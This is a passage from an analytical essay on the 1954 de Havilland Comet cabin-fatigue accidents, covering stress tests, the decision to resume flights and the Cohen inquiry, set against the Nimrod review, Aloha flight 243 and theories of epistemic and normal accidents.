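De Havilland objected that a stress of 43,000 at P had to be wrong, because it implied 86,000 at 2P, some 30% above the strength of the metal, and the company's own section had survived 2P. But stress doubles with pressure only while the metal is elastic. Because the metal was ductile, the corner stretched before the stress could reach 86,000. Sir Arnold Hall, Farnborough's director, also calculated the stress from the known theory of openings in cylindrical shells, and his results roughly agreed with the measurements.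 The assessors concluded that the true stress at the edge was probably over 40,000, far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

The assessors called it misleading to compare de Havilland's stress figure of 28,000 pounds per square inch directly with the estimate of 43,000. De Havilland's figure was an average over a few inches, while the 43,000 was an estimate for the one point where the stress should be greatest. Farnborough's report had widened the gap by adding 2,700 for other loads in flight, which gave 45,700, or 70% of the metal's strength, whereas de Havilland's figure covered the cabin pressure alone. Both the 28,000 and the 43,000 could be correct, but fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest, so an average was no guide to when they would start.

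Atkinson and his colleagues found that the stress at a single window could be 47,700 at one corner and 35,500 at another. Every crack in their test fuselage began at a countersunk rivet hole near a corner, not at the edge of the opening. The stress at the outer row of holes was about 20,000, perhaps half of that at the edge, but they estimated that the sharp rim of a hole could triple it. The rivets attached the window's reinforcement, so the reinforcement added stress concentrations of its own.

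On the aircraft lost off Elba, the crack probably began at a similar place, a bolt hole near the corner of a roof opening for a radio aerial. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the inquiry that he saw no need to pursue "the last final speck" that set off the failure. The general stress around the openings was so high that a mild irregularity would be enough to cause failure. Turner had much the same view of the last error before a disaster.

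### The 1953 test and the effect of overloading

Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, sat on a Ministry of Supply committee on the airworthiness of military aircraft, and through it the company first learned that cabins might need fatigue tests. A draft requirement of October 1952 added 10,000 applications of a pressure somewhat above P to the usual tests to 1⅓P and 2P. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a similar rule for civil aircraft, with 15,000 applications. The 15,000 applications were meant to cover all the flights an aircraft would make in its life, and the pressure above P to allow for some cabins wearing out sooner than others built to the same drawings.

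The Board's paper also suggested that riveted joints and the frames of doors and windows might have to be designed for 3P to pass. The Comet, whose cabin was designed for 2½P, was already carrying passengers. The paper identified the right parts of the structure seven months before the loss off Elba, but it was a proposal about cabins in general, and nobody had yet found anything wrong with the Comet's.

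De Havilland responded within weeks. In July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights, it began applying the working pressure to the front test section about 16,000 more times. By September the total was 18,000, including 2,000 earlier applications. (The FAA gives only the 16,000.) The test then ended when a fatigue crack grew from a small defect in the skin at the corner of a window. The company intended each cabin to last 10,000 flights, or about ten years, so it took the result as proof that the cabin was safe by an ample margin. The margin was smaller than it appeared, because the test pressure was P, or at most just over it, and so seems to have lacked the extra load that the draft rules included to allow for weaker cabins.

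The more serious problem was that this section had already been pressurised to 2P twice and to somewhat lower pressures twenty or thirty times. Overloading metal can make it last longer afterwards. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the metal at a corner stretches permanently once the stress reaches 45,000 lb per square inch, about the minimum in the specification for the Comet's skin, and never carries more stress than that.

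1. At P the stress at the corner is 43,000, and the metal is still elastic.
2. At 2P an elastic corner would carry 86,000. The real one stretches and carries 45,000, while the skin around it takes the rest.
3. As the pressure falls back to zero, the stress at the corner drops by the full 86,000, from 45,000 to minus 41,000. The stretched metal is now slightly too long for its place, and the surrounding skin squeezes it.
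4. When the pressure next rises to P, it adds 43,000 to minus 41,000, and the corner carries only 2,000.

Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the relief would be smaller than this. The assessors gave no figures, but they described the same process and said it could markedly reduce the stress where it had been greatest. Cracks then take much longer to form, and engineers had sometimes overloaded parts on purpose for this reason. The FAA explains the effect as cold-working, a change in the metal's properties, and treats it as the main reason the section lasted so long.

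No Comet in service had been pressurised to 2P. The highest pressure any had reached was 1⅓P, in a routine proving test, so the section whose test results reassured de Havilland was physically different from the cabins passengers sat in.

### The test at Farnborough

The two Comets that broke up over the Mediterranean had made far fewer flights than the 1953 test had covered. G-ALYP, lost off Elba on 10 January 1954 with all 35 people aboard, had made 1,290 pressurized flights. G-ALYY, lost near Naples on 8 April with all 21 aboard, had made 900. Ten days after the second accident, Hall decided that Farnborough should repeatedly pressurize a whole cabin. He regarded this as one of several lines of inquiry.

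His engineers used G-ALYU, a Comet from BOAC's fleet that had made 1,230 pressurized flights. They put its cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and raised the pressure by pumping more water into the cabin. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does little further damage and the engineers can see where the break began. If they had used air, the burst would have been equivalent to a 500 lb bomb explosion. They raised and lowered the pressure as it would change over a series of flights, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. After about every 1,000 simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 1⅓P.

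The cabin failed after 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 including the flights it had made before the test. The break started at the corner of an escape hatch with a window in it, during one of the tests at higher pressure. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the crack, which showed that it had already existed for several cycles, and the cabin would have failed after a few more flights at normal pressure. The test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, which shorten a cabin's life, and Walker thought that this total might correspond to about 2,500 flights in service.

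| Cabin | Highest pressure it had met | Pressurizations when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section, 1953 | 2P | 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank, 1954 | 1⅓P | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, lost off Elba | 1⅓P | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | 1⅓P | 900 |

Salvagers recovered little of the Naples aircraft's wreckage because the sea there was too deep, so fatigue of its cabin is inferred from the similarity of the two accidents.

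### How much cabins vary

An airline could not safely fly a Comet for 3,060 flights just because one had lasted that long. Cabins built to the same drawings differ in the exact thickness of the sheet and in the small regions of high stress around each rivet and bolt, so some last longer than others. Engineers call this variation scatter. At high levels of stress, the longest life can be nine or more times the shortest, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report. One test cannot show where the tested cabin falls in that range, so the cautious assumption is that it was the strongest and that the weakest might last only a ninth as long.

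Dividing the 1953 section's 18,000 by 9 gives 2,000 flights, more than either lost aircraft had made, so even a cautious engineer who trusted that result would have let them fly. The same division for G-ALYU's 3,060 gives 340 flights. Both aircraft had passed that number, and a cautious engineer with this result would have grounded them long before they were lost.

This is an illustration, not a safety rule. Experience suggested a range of at least 9 to 1, and with a wider range even the 1953 result would have given no protection. If the range had been 14 to 1, the weakest cabin might have failed at about 1,290 flights, the age of the Elba aircraft. A range of 20 to 1 would also have accounted for the Naples aircraft. The cautious assumption may also be too cautious. If G-ALYU was a middling cabin and the weakest lasted a third as long, the weakest would have failed at about 1,020 flights,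 between the ages of the two lost aircraft.

The Air Registration Board doubted that fatigue was the explanation because of these numbers. According to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a news report from November 1954, the Board's lawyer asked Walker whether he would have predicted a failure at 2,700 flying hours from the tank test alone, in which the cabin had lasted the equivalent of 9,000. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, took 9,000 hours as a fair average life and thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around a third of that. The results did not surprise Walker, because the lives of the three cabins differed by just over 3 to 1, well inside the expected range. Tye could suggest no other cause, and he agreed that fatigue would become the most probable one if investigators had eliminated everything else.

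Later tests gave some support to Tye's instinct about the average. Atkinson and his colleagues tested another Comet, G-ALYR, which had made 747 flights. They saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles, and the first failure came at about twice the life of G-ALYU. But they applied only cabin pressure, without wing loads, and concluded that such tests overstate how long an aircraft will last in service. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the cabin's life at that spot had gone. They doubted that inspectors would have found such cracks that early in normal service, so better maintenance was unlikely to have saved the two aircraft.

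### Which choices were managerial?

Bishop was both a director of the company and its chief designer, so job titles do not show whether a choice was managerial or technical. A better test is what the people making the choice were considering. It was managerial if they were weighing money, time or the market, and technical if they were judging how metal behaves.

By this test, the decisions to build a jet and to order it early were managerial. The cruising altitude, light structure and high cabin pressure followed from the decision to build a jet, once engineers had worked out what it needed to be profitable. A company that builds a conventional airliner does not have this problem with its cabin. That supports the weakest form of the reply, that a decision was among the causes, but it does not show that deciding to build a jet was wrong.

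The belief that a test to 2P ruled out fatigue was a technical mistake. De Havilland designed to 2½P, whereas a firm bent on saving weight at the expense of safety would presumably have chosen the legal minimum of 2P. The regulator's agreement may not have been fully independent, since four of the Air Registration Board's eighteen members represented aircraft manufacturers, four represented operators and four represented insurers. But the international requirements were the same as the British ones, so the error extended well beyond the Board.

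De Havilland's decision to test sections of a cabin without trying to measure the peak stress was both technical and organizational. Its doubts about calculating the peak were technical, but using strain gauges widely or giving up a complete cabin for tests would also have taken money and time, and somebody had to decide whether that was worth it. Farnborough made a similar choice when it began its own tank test. At first it fitted no gauges around the openings, partly because fitting them in so many places would have taken a long time. Its engineers measured the corners only after the cabin had burst.

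Reusing the overloaded section in 1953 is the choice that best fits the reply, and the FAA calls it the "significant misstep". Harper told the inquiry he had known that overloading might prolong the section's life, but had judged that this did not matter because the result amply covered the Comets, then and for the immediate future. Lord Cohen, who blamed nobody for the accidents, found this reasonable given what was known at the time.

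Harper's reasoning looks strong on the numbers he had. The section had lasted 18,000 cycles and no Comet had passed about 800 flights, a margin of more than 22 to 1. That margin covers either the scatter between cabins, 9 to 1, or the gap between the section and G-ALYU, about 6 to 1, which reflects overloading and other differences between the two tests. But the two effects multiply to about 54 to 1, which exceeds the margin. Harper had thought about overloading, and the draft rules had drawn attention to scatter. The error was to suppose that one margin was wide enough for both, when nobody had measured how much overloading helped.

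That was a technical judgment, but the choice of specimen was managerial. The old section was available, and a fresh one would have taken time and money, or an aircraft from the production line. Testing a fresh section was a specific alternative within the company's power. The 16,000 cycles had taken about two months, so a fresh cabin that failed near 3,000 could have done so well before January 1954. De Havilland might still have argued that 3,000 flights was nearly four times what any Comet had made, but that would have been much harder to argue to the Air Registration Board, which had just proposed a test of 15,000 cycles.

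A test of this kind before May 1952 would have been better still. When the Comet entered service, the evidence on its cabin came from the pressure tests and the 2,000 cycles, all on sections of the cabin rather than a complete one. G-ALYU failed at 3,060 cycles and G-ALYR at about 6,000, both well below the 10,000 flights de Havilland intended, so testing an unused cabin to failure would very probably have shown that the design was inadequate. But in early 1952 no rule required such a test, and the people who might have asked for it believed the test to 2P had already shown that the design was adequate.

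## Why the Comet flew again in 1954, and who was blamed

De Havilland remained confident in the cabin after the first of the two Mediterranean accidents, when G-ALYP fell into the sea off Elba on 10 January 1954. The people deciding whether Comets should carry passengers again saw no reason to suspect the cabin's main structure, and they let flights resume ten weeks later. This is the clearest managerial choice in the Comet's history, because everyone involved knew that an aircraft had broken up in the air and that nobody could explain why.

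BOAC voluntarily stopped its Comet passenger services as soon as it heard of the accident off Elba. Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation, told Parliament on 20 January that he had not grounded the aircraft, which would have meant withdrawing their certificates of airworthiness. According to Hansard's record of the exchange, *Comet Airliner Accident South Elba*, the two French airlines with Comets also took theirs out of service, while the Royal Canadian Air Force, which ran no public services, saw no need to.

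Ten days after the accident, Lennox-Boyd accepted that he would have "considerable responsibility" for restarting the service. He said he would have to face the question long before the public inquiry reported, and wanted to act early because he knew the value of the service. The government therefore already expected to decide without the inquiry's findings. One MP urged him to speed up the investigation because the grounding had serious consequences. Another asked him to correct press speculation that metal fatigue had contributed to the accident. Lennox-Boyd declined to favour or rule out any explanation, including sabotage.

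### The Abell Committee

The day after the accident, BOAC's chairman called a meeting at London Airport that set up a committee under Charles Abell, the airline's deputy operations director for engineering. Its members came from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's inquiry report, their job was to decide what modifications the Comet needed before BOAC could properly ask the minister to let passenger services resume. Engineers could do this by listing everything that might have gone wrong and choosing a fix for each item, without finding out what had destroyed G-ALYP.

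The committee considered six possibilities:

- flutter, a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces
- structural failure under abnormal loads, especially gusts
- a fault in the flying controls or the hydraulic units that moved them
- fatigue, chiefly of the wing
- explosive decompression of the cabin, chiefly through a defective window panel
- fire around the engines

The committee took wing fatigue seriously because cracks had just appeared under the wing of the first prototype after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours in tests at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough. G-ALYP had flown 3,681 hours. It asked for one modification and two special inspections of the wing, but recommended nothing about fatigue anywhere else.

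Abell later explained why the committee had worried more about the wing than the cabin. Gusts load a wing many times on each flight, whereas cabin pressure rises and falls far less often. But fatigue depends on the stress from each load as well as the number of loads, and nobody had measured the stress at the corners of the cabin windows. De Havilland's Bishop and Harper also still believed that the 18,000 pressurizations of their test section removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee did consider that a cabin might burst, but it concentrated on window panels and on damage from things like passenger steps.

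Fire remained its favoured explanation to the end. The inquiry report gives no reasons, but the first reports from Elba described an aircraft that exploded and crashed in flames. BOAC fitted high-strength steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, although there was no record of an engine of this type losing one. At that point, nobody had examined the engines from G-ALYP.

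Some evidence suggested that fire was not the cause. Italian pathologists examined the bodies recovered near Elba and found serious injuries from explosive decompression, and burns that appeared to have occurred after death. This suggests that the cabin burst before the flames reached anyone. The inquiry report lists the examination among the steps taken before the Naples accident, but does not record when the committee received the results.

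The checks on individual aircraft could not have exposed the problem. On 15 February 1954, engineers pressurized the cabin of G-ALYY to 11 lb per square inch, a third above its working pressure. The aircraft passed, but broke up less than eight weeks later. G-ALYP had passed the same test two months before its last flight. The test shows whether a cabin is strong enough on the day, but gives almost no indication of how many more flights it can stand.

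### The advice to the minister

Abell's report went to BOAC's operations director on 17 February, and the chairman sent it to the minister two days later. He wrote that if no further sign of the cause emerged before the modifications were complete, BOAC would have taken every possible step before resuming flights. By this reasoning, the Comet could fly again even if the cause was still unknown.

Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote to the minister that nobody had established a definite reason for the accident. He said the modifications nevertheless covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and that his Board saw no reason to hold back passenger services once BOAC had completed and flight-tested them. The inquiry report dates this letter 4 April, which must be wrong, because Comets were carrying passengers again on 23 March. Hansard (1954) records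 that Lennox-Boyd announced the resumption to Parliament on 8 March, so Lord Brabazon probably wrote on 4 March.

The Air Safety Board, a small advisory body, replied on 5 March and was more open about its doubts. It knew of no satisfactory explanation for the Elba accident. It thought a very violent gust would fully account for the loss of another Comet, G-ALYV, near Calcutta in May 1953, but could not exclude a different cause common to both accidents. It still believed that the engineers had done "everything humanly possible" and saw no justification for special restrictions on the Comet. It recommended a return to normal use after the modifications and test flights.

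The minister therefore had support from the airline, the regulator and a safety board, but all three relied largely on the same investigation. The regulator, the Air Registration Board, had members on the Abell Committee, as did de Havilland, which had also supplied the test that made everyone trust the cabin. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the regulator, also sat on the Air Safety Board, as did Sir Arnold Hall, whose laboratory at Farnborough would find the cause of the Elba accident.

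It is unclear who decided to resume flights. Lennox-Boyd said that BOAC made the decision with his "full concurrence", but according to the inquiry report, he gave permission on the advice of the boards. G-ALYY, on charter to South African Airways, broke up near Naples on 8 April, sixteen days after services resumed. BOAC suspended them again that night. By 12 April the minister had withdrawn the certificates of airworthiness, and Hansard (1954) records that he consulted the same two boards first.

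### Was it reasonable to resume?

Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that nobody deserved blame for returning the Comet to service, and he had good reasons. Airlines in Britain and elsewhere did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, so BOAC had been more cautious than was usual. The experts had dealt with every feature they then thought dangerous. The test section had survived about fourteen times as many pressurizations as G-ALYP had made.

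In March, nobody expected much more evidence from the seabed either. The Navy was searching at depths of 420 to 600 feet, with television cameras that nobody had used for this purpose before. A minister who had promised to wait for an explanation might reasonably have feared that none would come. By the end of August, salvagers had recovered about 70% of the aircraft, far more than people had thought possible.

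The second accident also helped engineers to explain the first. Hall's team turned to fatigue of the cabin mainly because the two accidents looked so similar, and because the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. It is therefore less certain that the investigators would have found the answer if they had waited. This doesn't justify the decision to resume flights, since nobody made it in order to learn from another crash.

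The first argument against resuming flights is that fixing every cause the experts could think of would protect passengers only if the real cause was among them. Even if the experts had been 90% sure that it was, and that the modifications had fixed it, there would still have been a 10% chance that BOAC was carrying passengers in aircraft with an uncorrected fault that had already killed 35 people. The inquiry report gives no sign that anyone tried to estimate this chance, even roughly.

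Lord Cohen also relied on the premise that only one Comet accident was unexplained when the boards gave their advice. That was the official position, but the Air Safety Board had told the minister in writing that it could not rule out a common cause with the Calcutta accident. Lord Cohen saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian court, which had attributed the Calcutta accident to the storm or to the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. He may well have been right, but the minister had to decide in March, when his advisers had that doubt.

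Airlines' normal practice after one unexplained accident is also a weak defence, because a second accident could plainly follow. Benchgrass' *The Comet Inquiry* (2025), a history blog post, discusses the Avro Tudor, an earlier British airliner. One disappeared over the Atlantic in January 1948 and another in January 1949, and nobody ever explained either loss.

The timing is harder to defend. Lennox-Boyd announced the resumption a week before the Navy raised the engines and the centre of the wing. The engines reached de Havilland's works on 21 March, two days before the first passengers flew, and the front of the cabin reached Farnborough on 15 April. When engineers took the engines apart, they found no sign that any had failed before the aircraft broke up. That result alone would not have ruled out fire, since leaking fuel can burn outside an engine. But it was relevant to the explanation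 the committee thought most likely, and waiting a few weeks would probably have been enough to get it.

The airline or the government could also have asked for a test of a complete cabin, but nobody had thought one necessary, so there was no result in March. Farnborough began such a test after the Naples crash, within about seven weeks of Hall's decision. Percy Walker, the head of its structures department, told the inquiry that Farnborough would probably not have agreed to the Comet flying on if it had known the result. The test cabin had lasted the equivalent of 9,000 hours, and the lawyer for the pilots' association asked Walker what the maximum safe life of a Comet's fuselage was, given that figure. According to the Press Association, Walker replied that he "shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all".

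Commercial and political pressure probably contributed, though there is no direct evidence that it decided the matter. The Benchgrass post argues that keeping the Comet out of service in the spring of 1954 would have been politically difficult. That is the blogger's opinion, and the post gets some technical details wrong, such as the cabin pressure, which it gives as 10 lb per square inch instead of 8¼. Lennox-Boyd's remark in January about the value of the service is better evidence of such pressure. But the same interests also gave the airline a strong reason to find the cause. The Spectator (1954) observed after Naples that no aircraft could succeed if it had unexplained accidents, however rare.

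The decision to return the Comet to service was acceptable by the standards of 1954. It was much closer to being defective when judged by the evidence that people could reasonably have obtained, because they could have waited for the engines and asked someone outside the committee to look again at the cabin test. The claim that "everything humanly possible" had been done was an overstatement while wreckage was still being recovered.

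The argument against the three-ages account, that technical-age accidents were also organizational, is stronger for the Naples accident than for the Elba one. If BOAC had kept its Comets on the ground, the 21 people aboard G-ALYY would not have died on 8 April. This was a realistic alternative, since the airline had already grounded them for ten weeks. But a short delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to learn about the cabin. If BOAC had waited another month and then flown the same aircraft, the accident would probably have happened a month later.

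### One cause and no blame

The Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser, submitted the questions that Lord Cohen had to answer. The most important ones, and his answers in February 1955, were these:

| Question | Elba | Naples |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the accident? | Failure of the pressure cabin through fatigue | No positive answer, but at least possibly the same cause |
| If several factors caused it, how far did each contribute? | "This does not arise" | Nothing to add |
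| Was it due to anyone's wrongful act, default or negligence? | No | No evidence of any |
| Was the minister properly advised in March 1954 that services should resume? | Not asked | Yes |

The inquiry report records discipline only for some of BOAC's inspectors, who had failed to refit bolts to a panel after a check in London. Engineers found the bolts lying loose in G-ALYY's wing during its stop in Rome and replaced them. Lord Cohen was satisfied that the mistake had nothing to do with the accident.

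His answer about contributing factors is odd given the rest of his report. He described at length the belief that a strong cabin could not fail from fatigue, the reuse of an overloaded test section, and the resumption of flights without a known cause. The Naples accident, if fatigue caused it, depended on all three. But he discussed them under the heading "Responsibility", where he asked whether anyone deserved blame. He found that nobody did, and he did not then count them as causes. His verdict could include a management decision only as a fault, so it left out reasonable decisions that helped to cause an accident.

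The question about the minister was also narrow, covering whether he had received proper advice but not whether he should have waited. The government set the limits of the inquiry too and, according to Hansard's *Comet Aircraft Inquiry*, refused to extend its terms of reference to the earlier Comet accidents at Rome, Karachi and Calcutta.

According to the Benchgrass post, the parties agreed during the hearings that the precise value and location of the stresses were irrelevant to the inquiry's purpose. The blogger guesses that they were agreeing not to sue each other, but the three technical assessors did examine the stresses in detail.

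The regulations required Lord Cohen to recommend ways of avoiding similar accidents. He wanted closer ties between the Air Registration Board and the government's research establishments. He considered making inspectors in aircraft factories answer to the Board instead of the manufacturer, but decided against it, partly because he thought the existing system gave manufacturers a sense of responsibility. According to Hansard (1955), the government accepted all his recommendations. So an inquiry held in the technical age found a technical cause but recommended changes to organizations as well as aircraft, because it had to answer separate questions about what caused the accidents and how to prevent similar ones.

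### Manuals that find what they look for

Modern investigators often work from a manual, which can have a similar effect. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) studied eight of these manuals. Each relied on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, and in general they covered people, technology, organization and information. The paper concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of its model. Each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix, so the model influences the remedies too.

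An investigator whose manual has a heading for organization will probably find something to write under it, though Lord Cohen had a heading for negligence and found none. The study is persuasive about what manuals direct people to look for, but to measure how much the choice of manual changes the findings, several teams would have to investigate the same accident with different manuals.

Factors other than manuals also influence investigations. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that many factors can constrain an investigation even when those in charge promise to be thorough, and that people rarely recognize the model behind their method. A later paper by Lundberg and colleagues, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), points out that investigators seldom apply modern accident models to their own work, although the same factors influence it.

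Reiman and Rollenhagen add that a major accident can show a model of safety to be wrong, but only until someone explains it in hindsight as fitting an existing paradigm. This warning applies both to people who now reinterpret the Comet as an organizational accident and to those who called it a technical one.

### The Nimrod review

A later inquiry into the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft developed from the Comet, reached a very different verdict from Lord Cohen's. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. A military board of inquiry found that the likely physical cause was escaping fuel reaching a very hot air pipe. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had assured themselves that the aircraft was safe, and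 who was responsible for any failures.

Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities", found that engineers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted a hot-air pipe in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. But Haddon-Cave gave most weight to the people who should have noticed the danger. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry had prepared a safety case, a document that sets out a system's hazards and the reasons for thinking them under control. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave judged the work careless, and thought that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

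He thought many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for some thirty years. He also described budget cuts and repeated reorganization at the ministry, which had distracted people from airworthiness. He criticized ten individuals by name, as well as the organizations.

The Abell Committee trusted the Comet's cabin because a test section had lasted 18,000 cycles, much as the Nimrod's custodians trusted their aircraft because it had lasted three decades. In each case several bodies had approved the aircraft, but none had checked the crucial assumption for itself. Haddon-Cave made these failings central to his explanation. He drew on James Reason's work on safety culture, which did not exist in 1955, and compared the Nimrod with Zeebrugge, Challenger and other accidents by then famous for their organizational causes.

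But the facts were also different. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks, and in 2004 a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave regarded as a missed warning. Engineers had long known that fuel must not touch a very hot pipe. The Comet's managers had no earlier case of a cabin cracking in service to warn them, and it is much more doubtful that they could have foreseen the failure. If Haddon-Cave had been asked the Attorney-General's question about negligence, he would surely not have given Lord Cohen's answer.

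It is harder to say what Lord Cohen would have written with Haddon-Cave's instructions. He would probably have said more about three endorsements that rested on one investigation, and about a minister who had promised an early decision, but he might still have blamed nobody. The two inquiries were half a century apart and dealt with different defects, aircraft of different ages and different rules, since nobody in 1954 had to write a safety case. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the contrast came from the questions asked and how much from the conduct of the people involved. Flixborough is better evidence that the investigator matters, because the official inquiry and later authors looked at the same plant and still disagreed about its management.

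## Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

Lord Cohen blamed nobody for the Comet accidents, largely because de Havilland had acted on a belief about fatigue that the regulator and other experts shared. The belief was false, but the company had good reasons for it. This is a serious objection to the reply, because if every competent engineer believed the same thing, a better-run company would presumably have done the same tests and flown the same aircraft, and its passengers would also have died.

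John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, calls such cases epistemic accidents ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) defines them as accidents that occur because a technological assumption proves wrong, although people had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand. His journal article *737-Cabriolet* (2011) makes the same argument, and its main example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof.

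### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, flight 243 left Hilo, Hawaii, on a short trip to Honolulu with 95 people aboard. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive, eight of them seriously injured.

The tear began at a joint between two panels of skin. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, the panels on early 737s overlapped by about three inches and were held together by glue and three rows of rivets. Boeing meant the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure, but it was difficult to apply, and some joints left the factory poorly bonded. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, which pushed the panels further apart, so the rivets had to carry the load. The rivet holes had a knife edge in the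 upper panel, which concentrated the stress, and small cracks grew at many neighbouring holes.

Boeing had good reasons to think that cracks would not destroy the aircraft. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out safely. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches, and Downer reports that engineers did not believe an undetectable crack could grow to that length between inspections. They had not allowed for a row of tiny cracks joining almost instantly into one longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

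The company had tested its beliefs. It assumed that the worst rupture would come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the 75,000 flights the aircraft was designed for, and found no major cracks. Flight 243's aircraft had made 89,680 flights, well above the design figure but far below the test figure. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft had spent much of its 19 years in warm, salty air.

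### Why a test can repeat the designer's mistake

Both tests relied on the same theory as the design. Boeing's engineers thought that the number of pressurizations determined how fast a fuselage fatigued, so they reproduced the pressurizations and left out the salt, the aging and the bad glue. A tester can control only a few of the unlimited conditions that might matter, so somebody has to judge which ones are relevant. If that judgment is wrong, the test may well come out as predicted and increase everyone's confidence in a false belief.

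Downer (2019) gives an example from biology in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. In the 1990s, a German company altered a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol and leave a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested the bacterium in sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then added the sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil in which wheat was growing, and the wheat died within two weeks. The bacteria had interacted with micro-organisms that sterile soil does not contain.

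People dispute how close this came to a disaster. Elaine Ingham, the lead researcher, later withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and she accepted that her fears of worldwide crop damage went beyond what she had observed. The case also supports the reply more than Downer allows. Somebody found the problem before anyone released the bacterium, by running a test that did not rely on the agency's assumption. An organization can find more such problems before release by paying outsiders to test its product in their own way, but it can't test every assumption, because nobody can list them all.

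Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the most rigorous beliefs are uncertain. His argument does not depend on any single accident. Strictly, it shows only that epistemic accidents are possible, but it would be very surprising if engineers' false beliefs had always come from carelessness.

More importantly, the accident may have been avoidable even if de Havilland's belief was reasonable. The company wouldn't deserve blame for holding a reasonable belief, but it might have tested a complete cabin for some other reason and found the flaw by luck. Downer's argument is convincing about epistemic accidents as a class, which no organization can eliminate, but much less convincing about any particular one.

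### Normal accidents and missed warnings

Downer compares his idea with Charles Perrow's "normal accident", where "normal" means inevitable in certain systems, not common. A normal accident happens when several minor faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. In Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, the faults were a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag that hid a warning light and a faulty relief valve, each unremarkable on its own. But a plant with millions of parts has so many possible combinations of faults that a very unlikely one will eventually occur.

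According to Perrow, the systems most at risk are both complex and tightly coupled. Their parts interact in unfamiliar ways, and a fault in one quickly affects the others, leaving people little time to step in. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so if its sociology department fails, the physics department can carry on.

Flight 243 does not fit this description, because one part failed from one known process. The Comet does not fit it either. Perrow calls these component failure accidents. In Downer's account, Perrow blames them on institutional shortcomings and holds that rigorous testing and thorough inspection should prevent them. This is nearly the same as the reply. Downer thinks it is wrong, because rigorous engineers can still test for the wrong thing.

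He derives five properties of epistemic accidents by comparing them with normal ones:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Is the same accident likely to recur? | No | Yes |
| Does it challenge engineers' theories? | Rarely | Yes |
| Do engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes |

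Epistemic accidents recur because every machine built on the same false belief has the same flaw. If flight 243's aircraft had survived that day, another 737 of similar age would probably have failed in much the same way. The shared flaw also makes these accidents instructive, since correcting the belief protects all the other machines. Engineers learned little about valves from the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, because they already knew that valves stick. Ignorance therefore excuses only the first accident from a given false belief. Downer says that if regulators went on testing bacteria in sterile soil and a later bacterium ruined the world's crops, that would not be an epistemic accident.

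Barry Turner studied disasters in which the information existed but the people who needed it did not hear it or understand it. Downer objects that a warning may be recognizable only in hindsight. Engineers see small irregularities in working machines all the time, and they need a theory to know which ones are dangerous. In practice, the two kinds of case can be hard to separate. Downer suggests that even the loss of the space shuttle Challenger might be partly epistemic, because its engineers could not have known in advance which irregularities mattered. But some of them had warned about cold weather, and calling the accident epistemic should not excuse the managers who launched anyway.

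Downer is more cautious about the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. He argues that the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when its owners built it, but concedes that the science had arguably moved on by the time the tsunami came. If it had, continuing to rely on the older science may have become unreasonable.

### How unforeseeable was flight 243?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not treat the accident as unforeseeable. The summary of its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the separated joints and fatigue damage, and lists management's poor supervision of maintenance as a contributing factor.

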